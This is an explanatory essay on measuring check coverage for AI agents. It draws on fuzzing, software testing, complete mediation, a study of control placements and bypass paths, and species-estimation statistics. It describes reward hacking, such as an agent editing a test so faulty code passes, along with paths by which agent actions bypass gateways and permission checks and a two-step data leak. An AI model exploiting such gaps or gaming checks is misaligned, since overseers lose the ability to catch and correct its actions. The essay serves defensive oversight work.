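# Measuring check coverage over open-ended action spaces

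## What code coverage counts, and what an agent's actions leave uncounted

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and call other services, then reads the results and picks its next step. Its overseers add checks to catch bad actions. A check here means any test, rule, monitor or verifier that inspects an action or a result and can flag, block or fail it. A verifier automatically decides whether a task counts as done and gives the reward. Check coverage is the share of a stated set of actions or failures that the checks inspect or catch.

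Suppose an overseer has 200 checks on a coding agent. Most are unit tests that the agent's code has to pass, others forbid the agent certain directories or commands, and a few are other models that read its logs. The overseer knows how often each check fired last month, but she can't calculate what share of the agent's possible misbehaviour the checks cover. The denominator would be the number of ways the agent could misbehave, which she doesn't know.

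Since the 1960s, software testers have had a figure that looks like the one she wants. It is called code coverage, and it is the percentage of a program's code that runs during the tests. Fuzzing, the branch of testing that depends on it most, shows why the figure works for programs and how much less it measures than people often assume.

### How a fuzzer uses coverage

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs, many of them slightly broken, to see whether it crashes. The name comes from a 1988 class project at the University of Wisconsin, in which Barton Miller's group fed random input to Unix utilities and crashed between 25 and 33 percent of them. But a program that reads images will reject a random file almost immediately, so a fuzzer using random input never reaches the code behind the first format check.

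A coverage-guided fuzzer gets round this by recording where in the program each input went. The best-known one is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. Before testing starts, the compiler adds a few instructions, called instrumentation, at each branch point, where the program can go one way or another. *Technical Details*, in the documentation for AFL's community-maintained successor AFL++, gives the added code in three lines. Each location has a random number, fixed when the program compiles. When a run reaches a location, the code combines that location's number with the previous location's, uses the result as an address in a small shared table, and adds one to the count there. Each slot in the table therefore stands for an edge, a step from one place in the code to another. After the run, the table shows which edges the input took and roughly how often.

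AFL begins with a queue of sample inputs from the user. It takes one, trims it to a shorter version that still follows the same edges, and makes variants by flipping bits, overwriting bytes and deleting or copying blocks. Then it runs the program on every variant. If a variant crashes or hangs the program, AFL saves it for a person to look at. If a variant takes an edge that no earlier input took, or takes a known edge a markedly different number of times, AFL adds it to the queue and later makes variants of it too. AFL therefore keeps an input that gets one step further into the image reader, and variants of that input can get further still.

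AFL can do all this without knowing how big the program is, since it only has to distinguish new coverage from old. Its status screen shows a percentage called "map density", but according to the AFL user guide this is the number of branch hits as a proportion of what the table can hold.

For a percentage of the program, someone has to count the program. That is possible because the program is a finite text, and a compiler can list every branch in it. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, worked with 24 C programs that have between about 6,700 and 526,000 branches each, 2.7 million in all. The possible inputs to these programs have no end, but every input has to go through the same listed branches. So the ratio exists:

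branch coverage = branches that ran at least once / branches in the program

The denominator has a flaw that matters in practice. Some branches can never run, whatever the input, for example because an earlier line rules out the condition. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, describes a security researcher whose fuzzer has run for a week and reached 60 percent of the branches. She cannot tell whether 70 percent is possible. She may already have reached every branch that any input can reach. (Böhme's remedy is to estimate the reachable total with the methods ecologists use for undiscovered species.)

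The denominator also depends on the unit counted. Twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row have 40 branches but 2^20 paths, which is over a million, and a loop can make the number of paths infinite. Testers mostly report branch or line coverage because they can count all the branches or lines in a program. A program with 100 percent branch coverage can still contain a bug that appears only after one particular combination of decisions.

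### A line can run and still hide its fault

Suppose a function adds the wrong tax to an invoice, and a test runs every line of the function without checking the total. Coverage is complete, but the test misses the bug. A fuzzer would miss it too, because fuzzers by default detect only crashes and hangs, and a wrong total causes neither. Testers can compile in extra assertions that make the program crash on memory errors, so the fuzzer detects more bugs, but someone still has to decide in advance what counts as wrong.

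Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested how closely coverage tracks a test suite's ability to find faults in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They took five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines, along with the tests their developers had written. From each program's tests they drew random subsets of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on, with 1,000 subsets at each size and 31,000 in total. They measured how much code each subset ran. They then used a tool to plant small errors in the program, such as a changed constant or a deleted call, and counted how many of them made a test in the subset fail.

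They kept two scores. The raw score divides the detected faults by all planted faults, and the normalised score divides them by the planted faults on lines that the subset runs. A simple identity connects the two:

detected / planted = (reached / planted) × (detected / reached)

Coverage relates to the factor "reached / planted" but not to the other factor. Inozemtseva and Holmes give an example with two imaginary suites. Suite A covers 50 percent of the code and detects 80 percent of the faults it reaches. Suite B covers 60 percent and detects 70 percent of the faults it reaches. If the faults are spread evenly over the code, A finds 40 percent of all faults and B finds 42 percent. B's coverage is ten percentage points higher, but it finds only two points more of the faults because it detects a smaller share of those it reaches.

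Across subsets of all sizes, coverage correlated strongly with the raw score. Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well one ranking predicts another, was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites both run more code and find more faults, so Inozemtseva and Holmes next compared subsets of equal size, and the correlation fell every time. For the date library Joda Time, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, the correlation with the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. For the database HSQLDB, the normalised score had a correlation of −0.35 with coverage even before they controlled for size, meaning that subsets that ran more code tended to detect a smaller share of the faults in it. Stricter kinds of coverage barely changed the results. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommended using coverage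 to find under-tested parts of a program and no longer using it as a target.

When the developers' full test suite missed a planted fault, Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that no test could detect it and left it out. That removed up to 35 percent of the planted faults in a program and gave the full suite a perfect score by definition. The shortcut was reasonable because sorting the missed faults by hand would have taken far too long. An overseer could easily take the same shortcut with an agent by counting only the failures that some existing check can detect.

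Researchers have also disputed the result itself. Böhme and colleagues report that Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, considered the way the study held suite size fixed a serious threat to its validity, and found a very strong correlation between coverage and bug finding in their own experiments.

Böhme and colleagues then ran the comparison for fuzzers, using real bugs instead of planted ones. They ran each of ten fuzzers on each of their 24 programs 20 times, for 23 hours each time, which took about 13 years of processor time. Automatic and manual sorting reduced the resulting 341,595 bug reports to 235 distinct bugs. As a fuzzer covered more code, it also found more bugs, with an average rank correlation above 0.9. But the ranking of the ten fuzzers by branches covered agreed only moderately with their ranking by bugs found, at about 0.5. Where two fuzzers differed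 clearly on both measures, the one that covered more code found fewer bugs on a minority of programs, usually 10 to 20 percent.

Their explanation is that reaching a place in the code often isn't enough to trigger the bug there. A line that divides one number by another crashes only if the second number is zero, and making it zero may take a particular series of earlier steps. They point to an older experiment in which random testing found more than half of the bugs in the last two thirds of the campaign, while branch coverage rose only from 90 to 94 percent.

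A follow-up from Böhme's group, *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), has since softened this finding. The team suspected that bug counts are themselves noisy because bugs are rare. They split the benchmark programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and compared the rankings. On the 2022 data, rankings by coverage agreed strongly between halves (0.84), while rankings by bugs agreed only weakly (0.37). Coverage on one half also predicted the bug ranking on the other half (0.63) better than bugs did. On Magma, a benchmark built around 138 known bugs, coverage and bugs predicted the bug ranking about equally well.

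So coverage is a decent way to compare two fuzzers, probably a better one than the 2022 paper suggested. But none of these experiments shows that covering 94 percent of branches means finding 94 percent of bugs, and the overseer's question was about an absolute share of that kind, not a comparison.

### An agent has no program text to divide by

An agent's action space is everything it could do in its setting, including the arguments it passes, the order of its steps and the ways it combines them. If an evaluator ran a coverage tool on the software that executes the model, the figure would be near its ceiling after a handful of prompts, because almost the same arithmetic runs for every prompt. That figure wouldn't help measure coverage of the action space, because the difference between a good commit and a harmful one lies in the numbers that pass through the code.

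An agent's actions are free text, program code and tool calls with arbitrary arguments. A shell command of 20 printable characters can take about 10^39 forms, most of them gibberish. That number alone doesn't prevent measuring coverage. A program that reads images can be given just as many possible files, but its source code sorts them into a few thousand branches. No comparable code sorts an agent's actions into kinds, let alone into harmless and harmful ones.

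Harm depends on context. The same command to delete a folder can be routine when the user asked to remove old build files and disastrous when the folder holds the only copy of the data. Harm also depends on sequence. An agent's job may include reading customer records and posting to an outside service, but posting a customer record to that service is a leak. A check that looks at one action at a time can pass both steps. In this respect, a trajectory, the sequence of actions an agent takes in one run, is much more like a path through a program, which testers could not count, than like a branch.

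An agent's action space can also grow. With ten tools and twenty steps, an agent can call its tools in 10^20 different sequences, ignoring arguments. Adding an eleventh tool multiplies that by nearly seven, while the 200 checks stay the same. Coding agents also write and run scripts, so they can add to their own tools during a task. A program under test changes too, but each new version comes with a new list of branches.

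The overseer can still draw up a finite list, such as permissions or known kinds of harm, and report what share of it her checks address. That number is valid if she names the list, but its denominator includes only what somebody thought of.

### Three numbers that share a name

People who say that their checks "cover" an agent can mean at least three things. Suppose the overseer's team has listed 120 situations to test the agent in and has run 108 of them. Over a month, the agent does 10,000 runs of 40 actions each, and 392,000 of the 400,000 actions go through at least one check. In 100 of the runs, the agent takes one harmful action, and the checks catch it in 60 of them.

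| What "coverage" refers to | Counted | Out of | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations tried in tests | situations in which the team ran the agent | situations on the team's list | 108 / 120 = 90% |
| Actions inspected | actions that at least one check looked at | all actions the agent took | 392,000 / 400,000 = 98% |
| Harmful actions caught | harmful actions that a check flagged, blocked or failed | all harmful actions the agent took | 60 / 100 = 60% |

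The share of situations tried is the measure most similar to code coverage. It has the same weakness as the invoice test, because the team may have run the agent in a situation and overlooked what it did there. It also has a weakness that code coverage lacks, because the team writes the list of situations, while a compiler produces the list of code to cover.

The share of actions inspected is a weaker measure than it sounds, because a monitor that reads every command has inspected 100 percent of them even if it recognises nothing. The figure is still useful, because checks can't catch an action that none of them looks at. In the example, up to 8,000 actions a month go uninspected, and the overseer can find out what they have in common.

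The share of harmful actions caught is the only figure that answers, or nearly answers, the question she was asked, but she cannot calculate it from her records. Her logs show the 60 harmful actions her checks caught but not the 40 they missed, so she cannot know that the total is 100. Her dashboard would look the same if the total were 60 and her checks had caught everything, or if it were 600 and they had caught a tenth.

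The original question was about possible misbehaviour, but even a known catch rate would cover only what this agent did this month. We could infer little from it about misbehaviour that was possible but never happened.

### The gap

For most purposes, the overseer does not need to account for every possible action. She wants to reduce the gap, which is the probability that the agent does something harmful or illegitimate that no check catches. Illegitimate actions include those that cause no outside damage, such as making a failing test pass by changing the test. This is an exploit, meaning behaviour that passes a check without meeting the check's purpose. An agent that earns reward through an exploit instead of doing the task is reward hacking.

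If a bad run contains one bad action, as in the example, the gap per run is

gap = h × (1 − c)

where h is the share of runs in which the agent does something harmful or illegitimate and c is the share of those that the checks catch. With h at 1 percent and c at 60 percent the gap is 0.4 percent, or 40 runs in 10,000. When a run can contain several bad actions, it counts towards the gap as soon as one of them gets through, even if a check caught the others.

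Because of the factor h, a high catch rate can go with a large gap. Checks that catch 99 percent of bad runs leave a gap of 0.2 percent if the agent misbehaves one time in five, while checks that catch only half leave a gap of 0.05 percent if it misbehaves one time in a thousand. The definition counts a small harm the same as a large one. It also ignores false alarms, so an overseer could bring the gap to zero by blocking everything. She therefore has to report the gap alongside the amount of useful work the agent still gets done.

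The definition doesn't need a list of actions. Branch coverage counts every branch once, no matter how often it runs, but the gap weights each action by how likely the agent is to take it, and probabilities can be defined over an infinite set. The 10^39 possible commands are therefore not an obstacle, since nearly all of them have almost no chance of occurring. In principle, she could estimate the gap by sampling runs at random and having someone judge each one carefully. She would need a judge who is more accurate than her checks, and a great many runs, because only 40 in 10,000 are bad.

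The drawback is that the gap is specific to one agent in one setting. Unlike a program's bugs, which stay the same while testers look for them, an agent's behaviour changes during training. If a new check stops one exploit from being rewarded, training favours whatever other behaviour is still rewarded, so the check itself can change both h and c. An overseer who adds a 201st check and sees the old failure disappear has learned only about that failure. To learn about the gap, she has to measure it again once the agent has adapted, using a way of recognising bad runs that does not depend on the 201 checks.

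## Coverage over a finite list of categories or channels

An overseer who cannot list every action can sort actions into kinds and list the kinds instead. An agent with ten tools can take any number of actions, but every tool call uses one of the ten, so the overseer can count exactly how many tools have a check. Most coverage measures that engineers have proposed for agents use a short list like this, whether of tools, situations the agent could meet, or channels through which an action can affect something outside the agent's software.

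No list has become standard. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), developers decide project by project when they have tested enough, for example by collecting edge cases, sampling trajectories or setting an acceptable failure rate.

### Tools, paths and situations

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes five coverage scores for an agent's tests. The simplest is tool coverage:

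tool coverage = tools the agent called during the tests / tools the agent has

If an agent has ten tools and the tests call three, coverage is 30 percent. Bhardwaj points out that one call with a trivial input counts as much as a hundred varied calls. He therefore adds boundary coverage, the share of listed extreme inputs, such as an empty list or a text of maximum length, that the tests have tried. Model coverage is the share of the developer's target language models that the tests have used.

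Path coverage measures how many of the possible paths were tested, where a path is the order of actions and tools in a run. Unlike the previous three scores, it has a denominator that nobody can write down. Bhardwaj either counts the routes through a fixed workflow up to some maximum length or estimates the total from the number of paths that appeared only once or twice. The estimate changes during testing, and one newly found path can raise it by more than it raises the count of paths found, so the score can fall after testers have explored more.

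State coverage has a similar difficulty. Bhardwaj sorts the states an agent can be in into coarse groups and calculates

state coverage = 1 − e^(−n/λ)

where n is the number of groups seen so far and λ is the number the tester expects for this type of agent. The score rises quickly at first and never quite reaches 100 percent. A tester who has seen 50 groups reports 63 percent if she set λ to 50 and 22 percent if she set it to 200. Bhardwaj concedes that choosing λ already takes some testing.

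He combines the five scores by multiplying them and taking the fifth root, so a zero on any score makes the total zero. The penalty for a low score is mild. A test suite that has tried only one of five supported models but is nearly perfect otherwise still gets about 72 percent.

Bhardwaj also claims that a suite that scores higher on every coverage measure should find at least as many faults. He cites one of his own experiments in support, but its results, from 5,250 runs, are token counts, costs and response times, with no coverage scores or fault counts. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured this relationship for code, but for agents it is still an assumption.

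Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, take their list from the developer's configuration of a system in which several agents share the work. The configuration states which agents exist, which tools each may or may not call, and which agents can hand tasks to which others. A small airline help desk with three agents and two tools has 13 items: three agents, two permitted tool uses, four forbidden tool uses and four handovers. A language model writes a customer request meant to trigger each item, and ordinary code then checks the log to see whether the item occurred. A prohibition counts as tested only if the log shows an attempt or a refusal, because a run in which the forbidden tool use never came up gives no evidence about whether the prohibition holds.

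Across ten such systems, the generated requests triggered 54 of 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of 48 handovers. They also triggered forbidden calls for 23 of 248 prohibitions, so the method finds real faults. However, the list omits any pairing of agent and tool that the developer has neither allowed nor forbidden. The formula also scores an empty list as 100 percent, so a developer who forbids nothing gets full coverage of prohibitions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh say that full coverage of this kind does not guarantee safety.

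The items that are easiest to list also tend to get the most tests. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) reports test coverage for the harness, the ordinary program around the model that carries out its tool calls and feeds back the results. Software can count the harness's branches, some of which depend on the model's output. Existing tests tried every outcome for 63 of 165 branch conditions that handle tool actions (38 percent), but for 14 of 98 that control how the agent's work proceeds overall (14 percent). Tool actions have set formats, so a tester can write examples by hand. Coverage was also low, at about 18 percent, for conditions that depended on free text from the model.

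### Lists of situations

A payment agent may handle an ordinary transfer correctly but fail to ask for approval when a transfer exceeds the agent's limit. Tool coverage would not reveal this failure, because the agent uses the same tool in both cases. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends a list of scenarios, including routine tasks, tasks at the edge of the agent's scope, network failures, contradictory instructions and hostile instructions hidden in outside documents. A "coverage record" shows which conditions, actions and safeguards the evaluators tested and which they did not.

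Developers of self-driving cars use a more systematic version, called coverage-driven verification. Testers choose dimensions that might matter, such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other road users, and give each a few values. They combine these values into buckets, such as rain on a motorway, and run simulations in each bucket with everything else randomised. They record how much they have tested each bucket and how often the car failed in it. They then add runs in little-tested buckets, correct the car where it fails and redraw the buckets as they learn more.

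A post on the Foretellix CTO Blog, from a company that makes testing software for such cars, proposes the same method for training AI systems to behave as intended. It suggests six dimensions, including the type of temptation, the agent's role and the severity of the outcome. If each has five values, there are 5^6 = 15,625 combinations of all six, which is a lot of buckets to fill with long simulations. Covering every pair of dimensions takes only 375 buckets (15 pairs with 25 combinations each), and the post recommends starting with pairs or even single dimensions. The drawback is that rarer combinations are then covered only by chance. A failure that needs three particular values can appear in only a fifth of the runs in a bucket that fixes two of them, and a failure that needs all six can appear in only one run in 625.

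The post includes a table with invented figures. In one bucket, an AI chief executive tempted by profit has had 23 percent of its planned testing and fails 0.5 percent of the time. In another, an AI researcher tempted by reputation has had 95 percent of its planned testing and fails 5.2 percent of the time. If the plan was 1,000 runs per bucket, the chief executive's lower failure rate rests on about one failure in 230 runs. Showing testing and failure rates separately is more useful than a single coverage percentage, because an overseer can see which low failure rates come from little testing.

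The post, written by someone who spent years introducing the method to vehicle developers, describes several weak points. Nobody knows the right dimensions for an AI system in advance. Simulations that last months multiply both the possible states and the dimensions, which he calls perhaps the hardest problem. He also considers the method less useful for security than for safety, since a failure rate means little once an adversary deliberately seeks the worst case. An agent in training doesn't need to look deliberately for a bucket its testers skipped, but if an exploit there earns reward, training will make it more common. The method therefore suits accidental failures, such as those of a car, better than reward hacking.

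### The same checks score 90 percent and 30 percent

The overseer from the earlier example has ten tools to watch and at least one check on nine of them, so she reports 90 percent coverage. A colleague asks whether the checks also work when the agent acts on something outside the company, or when nobody can undo the action. Dividing each tool's actions by target (inside or outside the company) and by whether they can be undone gives 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 cells.

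For six of the tools, her checks apply only to reversible actions on internal targets. For three more, they apply to reversible actions on both internal and external targets. Her checks therefore cover 6 + (3 × 2) = 12 of the 40 cells, or 30 percent.

| List she divides by | Covered | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Tools, by internal or external target | 12 | 20 | 60% |
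| Tools, by reversible or irreversible | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| Tools, by both | 12 | 40 | 30% |
| Irreversible cells only | 0 | 20 | 0% |

All five scores are correct, and she used the same checks for each. The score depends on the list as much as on the checks, so she can't compare her 90 percent with another team's 60 percent unless both used the same list. She also can't compare it with her own figure from last year if she has redrawn the categories since.

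Dividing every category into the same number of parts never raises the score and may lower it, but dividing only selected categories can raise it. Suppose she splits one well-checked tool into its ten subcommands, all of which the existing check handles. She now covers 18 of 19 categories, or 95 percent, but her agent is no safer.

How far any of these scores is from the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the checks catch, can be put in a formula. With n cells,

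catch rate = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where w is the share of all harmful actions that fall in a cell and d is the share of those that the checks catch. Category coverage replaces every w with 1/n and every d with 1 if the cell has a check and 0 if it has none. So it gives the right answer if harmful actions spread evenly over the cells and a check catches everything in its cell, and there is rarely a reason to believe either. If 80 percent of this agent's harmful actions are irreversible, her checks catch at most 20 percent of the total, whichever row of the table she reports.

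She can improve the estimate somewhat by weighting each cell by how often the agent uses that tool, which her logs show. A cell with half of the traffic probably deserves more weight than one the agent enters twice a year. But w refers to harmful actions, including those nobody noticed, and traffic is a poor guide to them because a rarely used tool for deleting backups may account for most of the damage.

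The empty cells are more useful than the total. If twenty irreversible cells have no check, she knows what to build next. Adding dimensions can always reveal more empty cells, and *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), which describes a system that generates unsafe cases to find what existing rules miss, concedes that complete coverage is unattainable in practice.

### When more variety finds less

A tester can fill more cells without getting closer to the failures. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, simulated a car on a 99-metre stretch of two-lane road, with pedestrians on the pavements acting as the testers. He called a test "interesting" when a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision, because such moments show how well the car reacts. He compared six kinds of simulated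 pedestrian in groups of one to five, running 500 tests for each combination of kind and group size.

Pedestrians that moved at random had by far the highest action coverage, a measure of how varied their actions were, but they produced fewer interesting tests than pedestrians trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. With a single pedestrian, 3.8 percent of the random pedestrians' tests were interesting, compared with 16.0 percent for the trained ones. With five pedestrians, the figures were 22.8 and 40.2 percent. Pedestrians that waited until the car was close and then crossed were among the lowest in action coverage, yet a single one produced interesting tests 11.2 percent of the time, about three times as often as a single random one.

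Part of this contrast may come from the study's design. A test stopped as soon as it became interesting, so pedestrians that were good at producing interesting tests had less time to do anything else. Franco-Vivo gives this as a reason why the better pedestrians covered fewer situations. Higher coverage also sometimes accompanied better results. The pedestrians that learned or planned ahead had higher action coverage than those that waited for the car, and when there was only one pedestrian, they also produced more interesting tests. The study also counted opportunities for the car to fail, not actual failures. Still, the same thing could easily happen with an AI agent. A program that calls all ten tools with random arguments would soon fill the overseer's forty cells, but hardly any of those calls would resemble what a capable agent would do to get round a check.

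### Listing the exits instead of the intentions

Every list so far has depended on someone thinking of the right categories. An older approach from computer security depends less on this, because it checks the channels through which data can leave a computer. An agent might leak a customer record for countless reasons and through countless sequences of steps, but the computer has a limited number of these channels. If every channel has a check, the overseer doesn't have to foresee the reasons.

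*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation as one of eight principles for designing secure systems: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper describes a wall around each protected object, with a guard at its only door. Its first example is computer memory. A small piece of hardware between the processor and the memory stores the start and length of the area a program may use. Whenever the program refers to a memory address, the hardware checks whether the address is within that area and blocks the access if it isn't. The same check works for all of the infinitely many programs that could be written, regardless of their purpose.

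"Every access" includes accesses outside normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder list start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a check may not be running. They also require a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and they warn against reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permission may have changed.

Engineers now apply the principle to AI agents. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that mediation is complete only if the agent can act only through the check. Isolation has to ensure this, for instance by running the agent in a closed environment whose only exit has the check on it. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining several controls on an agent, leaves it to whoever installs the system to list the kinds of effect that need protection and to send every equivalent route through the check. In one of its test cases, which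 has a direct route around the check, the effect that the check should have stopped took place even though every mechanism on the normal route worked correctly.

A list of exits is a claim about a particular computer, and it can be wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why it is hard to settle. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so to prove that a system meets it, the designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. They also point out that checking a file's permissions is not enough to establish whether a user can read it, because the user may be able to change the permissions, or change who is allowed to change them. In the same way, an agent that can install software or edit settings may be able to add an exit that was not there when the overseer made her list.

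### Fifteen paths and eight placements

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an AI agent's decision can take effect, grouped into nine families, and tests part of the list. The paths include calling a tool on a remote server, starting another program and handing work to a second agent. The paper also describes eight placements for a control, meaning software that checks the agent's actions while it runs. One of the eight is no control at all. The others include a gateway, which sits between the agent and its tool servers and reads the requests that pass through. A control can also use the harness's permission system or sit in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles files, programs and network connections.

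For each path and placement, they worked out one of three main outcomes. An action is checked if it passes a point where the control makes a decision. It is bypassed if it takes effect without passing the control or any other barrier. It is prevented if something outside the control's own rules, such as a network filter, stops it. Some outcomes depend on how the installer has set things up.

| Placement of the control | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
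|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Basic gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with all tool servers behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two remaining placements are harness permissions combined with a gateway, and a rule engine inside the agent's own process. Both have the same counts as harness permissions alone. Five paths bypass every placement outside the kernel, so adding more gateways or permission systems leaves all five unchecked. Toyoda and colleagues sorted existing products and research systems by placement, mostly from the systems' documentation. Gateways were the largest group and the kernel placement was the smallest.

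These counts come from reasoning about designs. To test them, Toyoda and colleagues installed real controls and had each agent harness carry out a fixed script of 15 actions, without a language model, so that every run was the same. Before measuring, they tried one action that the control had to refuse and waited for the refusal to appear in its log, so that they wouldn't mistake a control that was still starting up for one with gaps in its coverage. During the run, a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine.

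They then compared the two records. An action counted as checked if the control had logged a decision about it, and as bypassed if only the kernel sensor had recorded it. They accepted a refusal only when the kernel record confirmed that the action had not happened. The kernel record therefore shows the misses that the overseer's own logs leave out, at least for 15 scripted actions.

For gateways and harness permissions, the runs matched the derived outcomes for the kinds of action in the script. The kernel-level control checked seven of the 15 scripted actions (47 percent), allowing six and blocking one. On paper, the kernel placement covers 13 of 15 paths (87 percent). The two totals of 15 are unrelated, and the scripted actions belong to only four of the paths. A kernel-level control detects an event only if its makers have attached a hook, a small piece of code, to that type of event,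 and this control lacked hooks for some of the scripted actions. The placement sets an upper limit on coverage, and a given product can fall well below it.

Harness permissions combined with a gateway also checked seven of the 15 actions. The two controls had no checked actions in common, so together they checked 14 of the 15. Their identical coverage percentages don't show this, so anyone who wants to combine controls needs the list of items each one covers.

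### How far the list of paths can be trusted

The script used only four paths, so the outcomes for the other 11, and all outcomes that depend on set-up, are based only on reasoning. The kernel-level run is a reason to be careful with these outcomes, because its measured result differed most from the theoretical reach.

The list of paths may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues collected routes that actions take in real harnesses. They and two AI models then proposed lists independently, criticised one another's proposals and settled on 15 paths. This is a sensible way to find paths, but it can't prove that none are missing, and a new kind of tool or protocol can add one.

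Even with a complete list of channels, the coverage score depends on how people group them. Toyoda and colleagues explain several divisions that they expect readers to dispute, such as the one between a program that ends with the tool call and one that keeps running afterwards. Harness permissions check 5 of 15 paths, or 33 percent. When the paths are grouped into their nine families, harness permissions check at least one path in four families (44 percent) and every path in two (22 percent). Channels are still less arbitrary than categories of intention, since each one corresponds to something in the machine.

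A missing channel is also worse than a missing category of accident. If the list for a car omits rain on motorways, the testers know nothing about those conditions, but their results for other conditions still hold. If one channel out of 15 is unchecked, an agent that can choose its route may be able to send through it the same data that the checks would have stopped on the other 14. Checking 14 of the 15 channels therefore does not necessarily remove 93 percent of the danger.

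### Seeing an action and understanding it

"Checked" in these results means that an action passed a point where the control makes a decision. The control may have decided wrongly, or an administrator may have given it a rule that allows everything. Toyoda and colleagues did not measure how often the decisions were right, and they say that one confirmed refusal at the kernel does not establish that the control works well. The catch rate is again a product of two factors:

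caught / harmful = (checked / harmful) × (caught / checked)

guardscope helps with the factor "checked / harmful", and a placement that improves it tends to make "caught / checked" worse. A harness's permission system can see the name of the tool, the arguments and the conversation that led to the call. A gateway can read the content of the requests that go through it. The kernel can see that a certain program opened a certain file or connected to a certain address, and which program had started it. It doesn't see which tool call or conversation the event belonged to, and it also records events from programs that have nothing to do with the agent.

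The command to delete a folder can be routine or disastrous. A check in the harness can compare the command with the user's request. A kernel record shows both cases as a series of deletions in a folder. It can include deletions that the harness did not detect, but it contains much less information for deciding whether they were wrong.

Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions. A kernel-level control inspects 90 of them and recognises 20 percent of those as harmful, so it catches 18. A permission system in the harness inspects only 50 but recognises 60 percent, so it catches 30. An overseer who chose by coverage would pick the kernel-level control, which catches fewer. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining the two placements. In theory, that checks 14 of the 15 paths, and whether it checks the last one depends on the set-up. But for paths that only the kernel-level control covers, the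 overseer has only the kernel's poor description to judge by. Where both controls inspect an action, she has to match the kernel's event with the right tool call before she can use the harness's description.

Some harmful actions go through an inspected channel and look ordinary there. When a coding agent changes a test so that its faulty code passes, it writes to a file that it may well have permission to edit. Complete mediation guarantees that the change is checked, but the check must still detect that the change defeats the purpose of the test. The leak of a customer record in two permitted steps is difficult to catch for a similar reason. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished control over who can read information from control over what the reader does with it afterwards. They wrote that systems attempting the latter were rare and that their mechanisms were incomplete.

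*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that waits for more information before it decides. It sits at the boundary of an isolated system, where it sees everything that goes in or out, whichever tool the agent used, and tracks where incoming data came from. But whether an action is authorised often depends on what the user intended, which nobody can fully write down beforehand, so a monitor that has to answer yes or no at once will either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. Kairos holds an action's effects in a staging area and doesn't rule on them until the agent is ready to make them final, when more of the trajectory is known. The isolated system needs a staging area for every kind of data the monitor protects. The monitor also has to tell the agent when it refuses a held effect, because the agent would otherwise carry on as if the effect had taken place.

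## Estimating the unseen from the failures already seen

A list of categories gives the overseer no information about failures that nobody thought of. Ecologists face the same difficulty when they survey insects in a rain forest, because nobody has a full list of the species. They catch a sample, sort it into species, and use the number of species that turned up only once or twice to estimate what they missed. Böhme brought their methods to fuzzing in a framework called STADS (software testing as species discovery). Other researchers have since applied the same statistics to AI systems.

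### Insects, inputs and sessions

In STADS, a test input corresponds to a captured insect, and the program's behaviour on that input corresponds to the insect's species. Böhme mostly used the path through the program as the behaviour, since a fuzzer already records it. For an agent, the insect would be a session (one complete run), and the species would be a kind of failure. Sessions without failures make up one very common species, which the overseer can leave out of her count.

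Common species reveal little about the missing ones, because almost any sample would contain them. The rare ones are informative. If many kinds of failure have appeared only once, there are probably others that by chance have not appeared yet. If every known kind has appeared fifty times, there are probably few others of similar frequency. The estimates need only four numbers:

- n, the number of sessions
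- S, the number of kinds of failure seen so far
- f₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once
- f₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice

The discovery probability, U, is the chance that the next session shows a kind of failure not seen before. Alan Turing worked out an estimate of it while breaking Enigma codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

U = f₁ / n

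If we remove one session from the sample, its kind of failure is missing from the rest exactly when it appears once in the whole sample. This is true of f₁ of the n sessions, so f₁/n is a natural estimate of U, the probability that a further session will show a new kind of failure. The complement, 1 − U, is called sample coverage.

A different formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds, seen and unseen:

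total kinds = S + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Suppose the overseer has reviewed 10,000 sessions and found 40 kinds of failure, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice. The discovery probability is 12/10,000, or 0.12 percent, so sample coverage is 99.88 percent. The Chao1 estimate is 40 + 144/12 = 52 kinds in total, so she has seen about 77 percent of them.

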